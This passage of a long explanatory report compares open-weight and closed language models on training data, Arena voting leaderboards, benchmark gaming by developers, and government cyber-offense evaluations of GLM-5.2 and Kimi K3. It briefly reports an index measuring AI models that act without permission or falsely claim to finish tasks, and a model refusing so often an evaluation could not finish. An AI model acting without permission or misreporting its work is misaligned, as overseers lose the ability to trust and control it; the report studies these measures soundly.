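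The extra 30 trillion tokens probably don't explain Qwen's lead by themselves. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, going from 6 trillion to 36 trillion tokens lowers the loss of a model of fixed size by about 0.02, while going from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters lowers it by about 0.07. If the two datasets were equally useful, Olmo 3 32B should have beaten Qwen3 8B on almost every subject, yet the smaller model did better at mathematics, code and science. The formula is only a rough guide at scales this far from the experiments it was fitted to, but the result suggests that Qwen's data was better for learning these subjects, perhaps because it contained more material on them.

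Alibaba never released the base model of Qwen3 32B, so outsiders can't compare it directly with Olmo 3 32B's. Ai2 instead used the older Qwen2.5 32B, which was trained on about half as much data as Qwen3. Qwen2.5 beat Olmo 3 by 9 points on coding and 3 on mathematics, but lost by 11 on reading and open-ended questions.

### Reasoning models

Both teams trained their base models further to reason at length before answering. Ai2 released a 32B reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed. Ai2 then continued this training for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

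| Test | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| HumanEvalPlus (short programs) | 91.4 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programs) | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
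| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |

Olmo 3.1 matches or beats Qwen3 on mathematics and is far better at following precise instructions. It trails on harder programming and logic puzzles, and by about 10 points on graduate-level science. Its lead on AIME is a little smaller than it appears in Ai2's results, because Ai2 limited every answer to 32,768 tokens, while Alibaba allowed 38,912 and reports a score of 72.9 for Qwen3.

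The smaller models show a similar pattern with larger gaps. Olmo 3 7B ties Qwen3 8B on the MATH benchmark, at 95.1%, but scores 8 points lower on MMLU, 11 lower on LiveCodeBench and 19 lower on ZebraLogic.

### Token counts in other families

The table puts the two families beside other open-weight models. The developers supplied the figures for Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi.

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens |
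|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | about 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 17 billion | about 22 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 17 billion | about 40 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 37 billion | about 15.6 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 0.6 to 32 billion | 36 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 13 billion | 17 trillion |
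| Olmo Hybrid | 2026 | 7 billion | 6 trillion |

A larger token count doesn't reliably mean a better model. Llama 4 Scout has the largest count in the table, but in Alibaba's own tests the base version of Qwen2.5 32B beat it on 12 of 15 benchmarks, with about half as many tokens and slightly less compute. The counts are also not strictly comparable, because tokenizers split text differently. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a Korean-English model, notes that its 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers tested.

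*Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) describes a corpus drawn entirely from public sources and more than three times the size of Olmo 3's main mixture. The English text comes from DCLM, FineWeb and the human-written part of Nemotron-CC, and the text in 13 other languages comes from FineWeb2. The team filtered each language separately and added rephrased text. Part of Trinity Large's training data came from this project.

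In a controlled test with 3-billion-parameter models, this curation raised scores in the other languages by an average of 17% relative to the source datasets. The paper also says that models trained on 1 trillion tokens of the corpus match well-known open models in several languages with 4 to 10 times less compute. That comparison covers only three kinds of test, none of them in coding or advanced mathematics. The team works for DatologyAI, the company behind *BeyondWeb*, and has the same commercial interest in the results. At least one of the compute comparisons looks too favorable to DatologyAI. The paper says that SmolLM3 used ten times as much compute as DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model, but *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts SmolLM3's pretraining at 11.2 trillion tokens, which for a 3-billion-parameter model means about four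 times as much.

### Why the scores cannot isolate data quality

Olmo 3's results don't prove that good data can replace 30 trillion tokens, because the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families differ in much more than their pretraining text.

Architecture alone can change how much training a model needs. Alibaba found that its mixtures of experts matched dense models trained on the same data while using a fifth as many active parameters. Ai2 (2026) reports that Olmo Hybrid, which replaces part of Olmo 3's design, reached the same MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also lists Kimi Linear, a mixture of experts that was trained on about as many tokens as Olmo 3 7B with less than half the compute. It scored 68.5 on mathematics, against 54.6 for Olmo. Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters in total, so its size may have helped as well as its data.

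Distillation complicates the comparison further, because Olmo 3 was trained partly on text generated by Qwen models. They generated or rewrote at least 10 billion of its 100 billion midtraining tokens, partly because existing datasets generated by Llama carried licence restrictions. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, then generated most of the worked solutions for post-training. Adding more solutions from Qwen3 32B made Olmo worse. According to Lambert's article *Olmo 3*, the team instead paired each Qwen3 32B answer with a weaker one from Qwen3 0.6B and trained Olmo to prefer the better answer, which worked well. Olmo's 6 trillion tokens therefore exclude the much larger amount of text used to train the Qwen models, just as phi-1's low training cost excluded the cost of training GPT-3.5.

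Alibaba distilled its own smaller models too. Qwen3 8B learned to reason from the 32B and 235B models, and this took a tenth of the computing time of the full post-training process. Ai2 thinks this distillation is the main reason Olmo 3 7B trails Qwen3 on knowledge. However, the base version of Qwen3 8B was already 17 points ahead on MMLU's science questions before the distillation, so most of the gap probably comes from pretraining.

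Post-training can also change a model's scores a lot with very little data. Alibaba used only 3,995 problems in Qwen3's reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the 235B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1. Most of Olmo 3.1's lead on AIME 2025 likewise came from the extra 21 days of training, with no change to the base model. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains came from post-training, and the two models have the same pretraining token count.

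Olmo 3 shows that a developer with about 6 trillion tokens and access to other companies' models can get close to Qwen3 on many tests. Ai2's midtraining experiments are better evidence on data quality because they changed only the data mixture.

### What published data lets outsiders check

Anyone with a model's weights can test what it does, but finding out why often requires the training data, most clearly when test questions may have leaked into it (contamination). Ai2 searched its midtraining sources for test questions and found entire test sets, including all of GSM8K, in datasets that other groups had published. The team then trained on the data with and without the matches. Removing them lowered scores on several tests, including DROP and SQuAD, which suggests that the leaked questions had inflated those scores. The GSM8K score went up, apparently because the leaked questions were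 in a different format from the test.

Ai2 concentrated this search on the later stages of training, but other researchers can repeat it on Olmo 3 and extend it to the main pretraining text. With Qwen3, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as lower scores on newly written questions.

Researchers can also draw wrong conclusions about training methods when they don't know what data a model was trained on. *Olmo 3* cites studies in which reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards improved scores as much as rewarding correct answers. One explanation is that the models had already seen the test questions, and reinforcement learning merely brought out what they remembered. Ai2 released versions of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with test questions removed from the later stages of training, so that researchers can study the method without this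 problem.

Published data also helps people trace particular behaviour back to a model's training. GeekWire reports that Ai2's OlmoTrace tool links a model's reasoning steps to the training data that influenced them. Researchers can use the snapshots to see when a model learned something. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used Olmo and two older families, Pythia and GPT-2, to study how models acquire language. Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, lists other uses, including research on forgetting, fine-tuning and new architectures.

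Finding a passage in the training data doesn't prove that it caused a model's behaviour. The most direct test is to change the data and train again, but few groups can afford to do this at full scale. For this reason, Ai2 also published a 150-billion-token sample of its main mixture. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the sample takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, a fortieth of the compute used for Olmo 3 7B.

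## Llama 4 and the ranking of models by human votes

Fixed tests, such as those used to compare Qwen3 and Olmo 3, become less useful when their questions leak into training data. They are also a poor measure of how much people like a model in ordinary conversation. A preference arena is a site that ranks models by human votes. Users ask their own questions and vote for one of two anonymous answers. The best-known arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

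In April 2025, Meta advertised its new open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, with an arena score earned by a different version. The version people could download ranked much lower.

### From votes to scores

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from Model A and Model B. They can continue the conversation, then vote for one of the answers, call it a tie, or reject both as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the models and shows their names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible don't count.

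A simple win rate would favor models that faced weak opponents. The arena first corrected for this with Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two players' scores after each game. It then switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits every score to all the votes at once. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that scores updated vote by vote never settle on the true values, while Bradley–Terry scores do, if true values exist.

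The model turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's score minus B's. With a lead of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of decided votes. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. The fitted scores are the ones that make the actual votes most probable. Adding 50 points to every model's score would leave the predicted win rates the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

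The arena can compare two models that were never matched against each other. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C. This works only if people's preferences are reasonably consistent. If A is best at code and C at poetry, the result depends on what visitors ask for.

Each score has a confidence interval, which shows how far chance could have moved it. The table gives the top of the ranking that Arena (2026) published on 26 February.

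| Place | Developer | Score | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 8 | 6,583 | 1–4 |
| 2 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 7 | 7,454 | 1–4 |
| 3 | Google | 1500 ± 9 | 4,052 | 1–5 |
| 4 | xAI | 1495 ± 10 | 3,818 | 1–6 |
| 5 | Google | 1486 ± 4 | 38,248 | 4–6 |
| 6 | OpenAI | 1481 ± 10 | 3,605 | 3–11 |

Arena works out the possible ranks by comparing these intervals. The fifth model's true score could lie anywhere from 1482 to 1490. Three models have intervals that start above 1490, so its best possible rank is fourth. Five other models have intervals that extend above 1482, so its worst is sixth. The first four models are effectively tied, and a model can reach first place with a lead that chance could easily produce. The intervals also don't account for the error that arises if the arena's visitors want different things from other people who use AI, as they may.

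### Style control

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the arena, introduced a correction called style control. For each vote, it measures how the two answers differ in length and in their number of headings, bold passages and list items. It then adds these differences to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + s)/400))

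The new term, s, is the number of points A's style is worth in that vote. The computer estimates the value of each style feature and the models' scores together from the votes. Suppose A leads B by 60 points without the correction, and A's longer answers account for 40 of them. With the correction, A's lead falls to about 20 points, and its expected share of decided votes when the two answers are equally long falls from 59% to 53%.

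On difficult prompts, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place with a version of ChatGPT-4o and raised Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to third. Arena now applies style control to its main ranking and publishes a separate ranking without it.

Style control may take away deserved credit when a longer answer is better because it includes a step that the shorter one left out. Its four original features also don't measure flattery, humour or a confident tone, so it doesn't correct for them.

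Arena has since used the same method on other biases. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two that appeared when Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. People favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation.

### Two versions of Maverick

In its launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Willison, Meta reported an arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But Meta had tuned this version for conversation and hadn't released its weights.

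In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving that version, promised to update their rules and added the downloadable version to the arena.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the downloadable version ranked 32nd by 12 April. Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* places it behind several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Decoder cautioned that many of the score differences between models were marginal, but a drop from second to 32nd is too large to dismiss for that reason.

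Meta had called the high-scoring version experimental, so its announcement was not strictly false, but it was misleading for anyone choosing a model to download, because they couldn't get that version's weights. The released Maverick did respectably on other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page places it 15th of 101 models at its release, on an index that combines fixed-answer benchmarks.

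### Testing many versions in private

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the arena's problems went well beyond Maverick. They analysed about 2 million comparisons and 243 public models from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the team worked at Cohere, which submits its own open-weight models to the arena. The team began investigating after one of those models seemed to appear less often than closed models.

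The team found that Meta had tested 27 anonymous variants in one month before launching Llama 4. Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had tested none. Developers could see their results privately and publish only the best result.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied that its policy was secret or favoured large companies. It said that any developer could test unreleased models and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also pointed to rules published in March 2024, in which LMSYS (2024) did describe anonymous tests with private results. However, LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests the rules had been unclear on this point.

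Choosing the best of several scores gives a developer an advantage even if all the variants are equally good, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise.

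The two sides disagreed about how large the benefit is. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which is inconsistent with that result.) LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that new votes would gradually remove it.

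These estimates differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the variants. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, luck alone gives a variant's score a standard deviation of about 6 points. The highest score among 50 identical variants would then be about 14 points too high on average, close to LMArena's estimate. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the standard deviation would have to be about 27 points. Luck alone would not produce that much spread with so many votes, so voters would have to prefer some variants to others. New votes would remove only the part of the gain that came from luck.

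LMArena considers this second gain a benefit because the arena helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues see it as unfair because a company with many attempts can overtake one that has better models but only one attempt. Choosing the variant that voters like most is also a problem if that variant is worse at things they don't check.

### Unequal shares of battles and data

Each comparison also gives a developer information about what people ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and another 41 fully open models received 8.9%.

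LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the total and that the paper had undercounted them by leaving out models such as Llama and Gemma. The dispute is mostly about labels, since the paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

Singh and colleagues also found that the arena showed some models much more often than others. On the busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of comparisons, while the highest share for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That policy is reasonable for a chat site, but it also gives the leading developers more data to improve their models.

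Open-weight developers face a further disadvantage if another company hosts their model. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt sent to it. Under the rules at the time, developers that relied on another host could ask the arena for only 20% of the data involving their models.

To measure how much this data helps, the team fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of arena data. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts. GPT-4o chose between each model's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B.

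| Share of arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. The model seems to have learned to write more appealing answers without gaining general knowledge.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show how people would vote in the arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen the test because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's. That correlation makes a real gain in the arena likely, but its size is unknown because a model trained on arena data might do better with an AI judge than with human voters. Old prompts are at least somewhat useful for predicting new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received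 from the arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

The last major charge was that the arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% of open-weight models and 80% of closed ones. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts, while the questions people ask continue to change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. When the team simulated such a change with four models, retiring one halfway through altered the final ranking. LMArena agreed to mark retired models publicly.

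### The rules and the company in late 2026

The arena adopted some of the critics' proposals. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out its current rules, which address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a score published before its model's release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and must release it within two weeks. Arena removes the score if the two versions differ.

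Developers can still test several variants anonymously, with no fixed limit on the number, and keep the results private. The critics had wanted Arena to publish every result and suggested a maximum of three variants at a time. Instead, Arena labels a score "preliminary" if it includes votes from before the model's release, and removes the label once enough new votes arrive. This helps correct scores that were high by luck, but not those of variants chosen for their popularity. At least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one.

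Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and adjusts its calculations to account for some models appearing more often than others. In May 2025 it said it would publish all the votes behind its ranking from that July (LMArena, 2025), but its current rules commit it to publishing only portions of the data.

The arena became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million that May. It began selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that these were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

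Arena therefore earns money from some of the companies it ranks. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* highlights this conflict of interest. When it became a company, LMArena promised to remain neutral. Even if customers can't influence their rank directly, they can buy detailed analyses of what voters prefer, which would help them tune their models to win votes.

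### How open-weight models rank

On 22 November 2026, the text ranking published by Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google, Anthropic and Meta made all of the top 15 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, scored 1,458, so the formula predicts it would win about 40% of decided votes against Gemini. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 1,481 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 1,476. Both companies, like DeepSeek, are Chinese and have published the weights of many of their models.

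Older open-weight models, including several discussed earlier, are now far down the list.

| Model | Rank of 427 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 124 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 131 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 227 |
| Qwen3 32B | 234 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 257 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 260 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 312 |
| Phi-4 | 331 |

Tunguz (2026), an investor, compared the best arena scores of open and closed models since 2023. Open models caught up after DeepSeek-R1 appeared in early 2025 and stayed close for almost a year, then fell behind again as stronger closed models came out in 2026.

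### What the votes capture and what they miss

Votes are good evidence of which answers people prefer in short, open-ended chats, and they can reveal weaknesses that fixed tests miss. Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions, but in the ranking by votes it is 95 places below the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The low rank fits Phi-4's known weaknesses in factual recall and following instructions.

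The arena is less useful for comparing models on difficult work. A March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o ranks 101st, while GPT-5.2, a reasoning model that joined the ranking nine months later, ranks 108th even at its high-effort setting. The newer model is much stronger at mathematics and programming, but many everyday questions don't need that strength. To address this, Arena launched a separate ranking in November 2025 based on expert-level prompts, which then made up only 5.5% of all prompts.

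Voters also can't easily judge whether an answer is true, since people often ask about things they don't know. In March 2026, Arena tested more than 80 models with questions based on nonsensical premises. The share of answers that clearly challenged the premise ranged from 2% to 91% across models. A voter who doesn't notice that a premise is nonsensical may well prefer a confident answer that accepts it.

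The ranking also depends on which questions people ask. Singh and colleagues note that the arena's visitors include many developers, and that one sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) challenges the assumption behind a single ranking, that everyone wants the same things from a model. Someone who wants brief answers and someone who wants full explanations could reasonably rank the same models differently.

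Long tasks are even harder to judge with a quick vote, because a person would have to check files, run programs and notice anything the model did without permission. Arena has introduced separate rankings for this kind of work. Code Arena, launched in November 2025, has people compare working websites and applications. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, tracks models on real tasks and records signs of success or failure, such as whether users download the resulting files or object to what the model did. That month, Arena (2026) announced that GLM-5.2 ranked tenth on Agent Arena, well ahead of every other open model.

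The Alignment Index, added in October 2026, uses the same sessions to measure how often a model acts without permission, attributes information to the wrong source or falsely reports finishing a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). In the following month's text ranking, OpenAI had no model in the top 15 and Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth.

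These newer measures have problems too. Agent Arena's original score for responding to corrections counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model therefore had more chances to earn credit the more mistakes it made, and none if it got everything right. In September 2026, Arena changed the calculation to include every turn it could judge. Two weeks later, it also began using another language model to detect failed computer commands, replacing simple rules that had flagged some correct tests as failures.

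## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: how far open models trail closed ones

The frontier gap is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. Arena's ranking doesn't show this delay, which evaluators usually express in months. In mid-2026 they measured it most closely for two Chinese models: GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July with the weights to follow later that month. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and seven months, depending on the tests and on how evaluators decide that one model has matched another.

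### From scores to months

The simplest way to measure an open model's lag is to count the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb applied this rule to the Intelligence Index, a general score that Artificial Analysis compiles from several hard benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 103 days (3.4 months) earlier, on 5 March. The best closed model at the time of GLM-5.2's release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

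An open model's lag is smallest on the day of its release and grows daily until a better open model appears, so Epoch AI averages the lag over time. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and recalculates it many times from random samples of the results. If the open model beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, the closed model no longer counts as "clearly better", and Epoch treats the open model as having caught up. The rule is generous because an open model can pass it even when it is probably worse. Requiring a higher score outright would raise the average lag to six months.

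For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. K2.6 had not yet matched Gemini under the strict rule, so its lag was at least five months. Under the generous rule, the two might count as level, because the margin of error on each score is larger than the difference between them.

Epoch also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. So a four-month lag can correspond to an improvement that took OpenAI twice as long to make.

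### Fixed answers, agent tasks and combined scores

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used both fixed-answer tests, in which each question has one correct answer, and agent tasks, in which a model gets tools and a goal that may take hundreds of steps to reach. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

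| Test | Kind | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | Fixed answer | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Fixed answer | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Agent | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Agent | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
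| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Agent | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | Agent | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score close to full marks on the two fixed-answer tests, so those tests alone show almost no gap. The agent tasks are harder, and GLM-5.2 comes last of the four on every one.

Developers choose which test results to publish, which can make a model look closer to the frontier. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the model on PortBench, its own unpublished benchmark, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Zhipu's figures may still be accurate, since CAISI reproduced the company's results on two fixed-answer tests, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. Zhipu and CAISI disagree about which tests best represent coding ability.

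### The 400-point scale

CAISI uses item response theory to combine its test results. Psychologists developed this method to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI gives each model a rating and each task a difficulty, using the values that best fit all the results. On the scale of CAISI's charts, a model's chance of succeeding at a task follows Arena's formula, with the task's difficulty in place of the second model's score.

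A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving any task by ten, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. If the weaker model has a 10% chance, the stronger one has a 53% chance, and if the weaker model has a 1% chance, the stronger one has a 9% chance.

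The method can compare models evaluated on different tests and fill in missing results. CAISI ran only some of the CTF Archive tasks on DeepSeek V4 Pro and used the method to estimate that it would score 32% on the full set. But a single rating assumes that every task ranks the models in the same order. A model that is good at mathematics and poor at hacking violates this assumption, so CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber ability.

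On the overall scale, which draws on 15 benchmarks and 35 models, GLM-5.2 was close to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. On the cyber scale, it was close to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of just over four months.

### GLM-5.2 on short tasks and in a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, reached a similar estimate for cyber ability using different tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

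The first part of the evaluation used 70 short tasks, each calling for a particular security skill. AISI sorted them by the experience that a person would need:

- 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 for people with roughly one to three years of security experience
- 19 for people with three to ten years
- 8 for experts with ten years or more

Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older. The expert-level result is the least certain because each model made only 40 attempts. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and each open model still matched the same closed models as before.

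AISI matched DeepSeek V4-Pro to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, put V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. On that reading the lag could be as long as eight months, so choosing the closest closed model takes some judgement.

The second part tested whether a model could complete a long attack by itself. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where the attack takes 32 steps from first access to the final goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

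Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked a particular skill or could not sustain a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

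AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has few such networks, but they agree with the findings of another evaluator, Irregular. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on short, self-contained problems. The model often completed the early stages of longer scenarios but never solved one.

### Kimi K3

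UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results a week after its launch. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model clearly better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
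|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe result | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result on ExploitBench, an attack that lets the attacker run any code on the target. However, it completed the attack on the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models that were already public had done so before, the best in six or seven attempts out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulation has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

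Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long tasks, because it kept track of what it had done and recovered from failed approaches. On Irregular's hardest set, which uses real targets, neither model produced a verified success.

These results give only a rough estimate of the lag. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. Scores on the same benchmark can also vary somewhat between evaluations. Earlier that month, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, three points below its score in the joint evaluation.

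Kimi K3 did much better on general benchmarks than on these cyber tests. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the difference. A US official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain little about hacking. This explanation is plausible, but the scores would look the same if Moonshot had trained less on security. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber ability than overall, so open models don't always lag most on hacking.

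### When the stronger model refuses

Both institutes tested the closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which outside evaluators usually can't do. SaferAI, a non-profit, had this problem when it compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber or biology tasks and was only a few months behind in ability.

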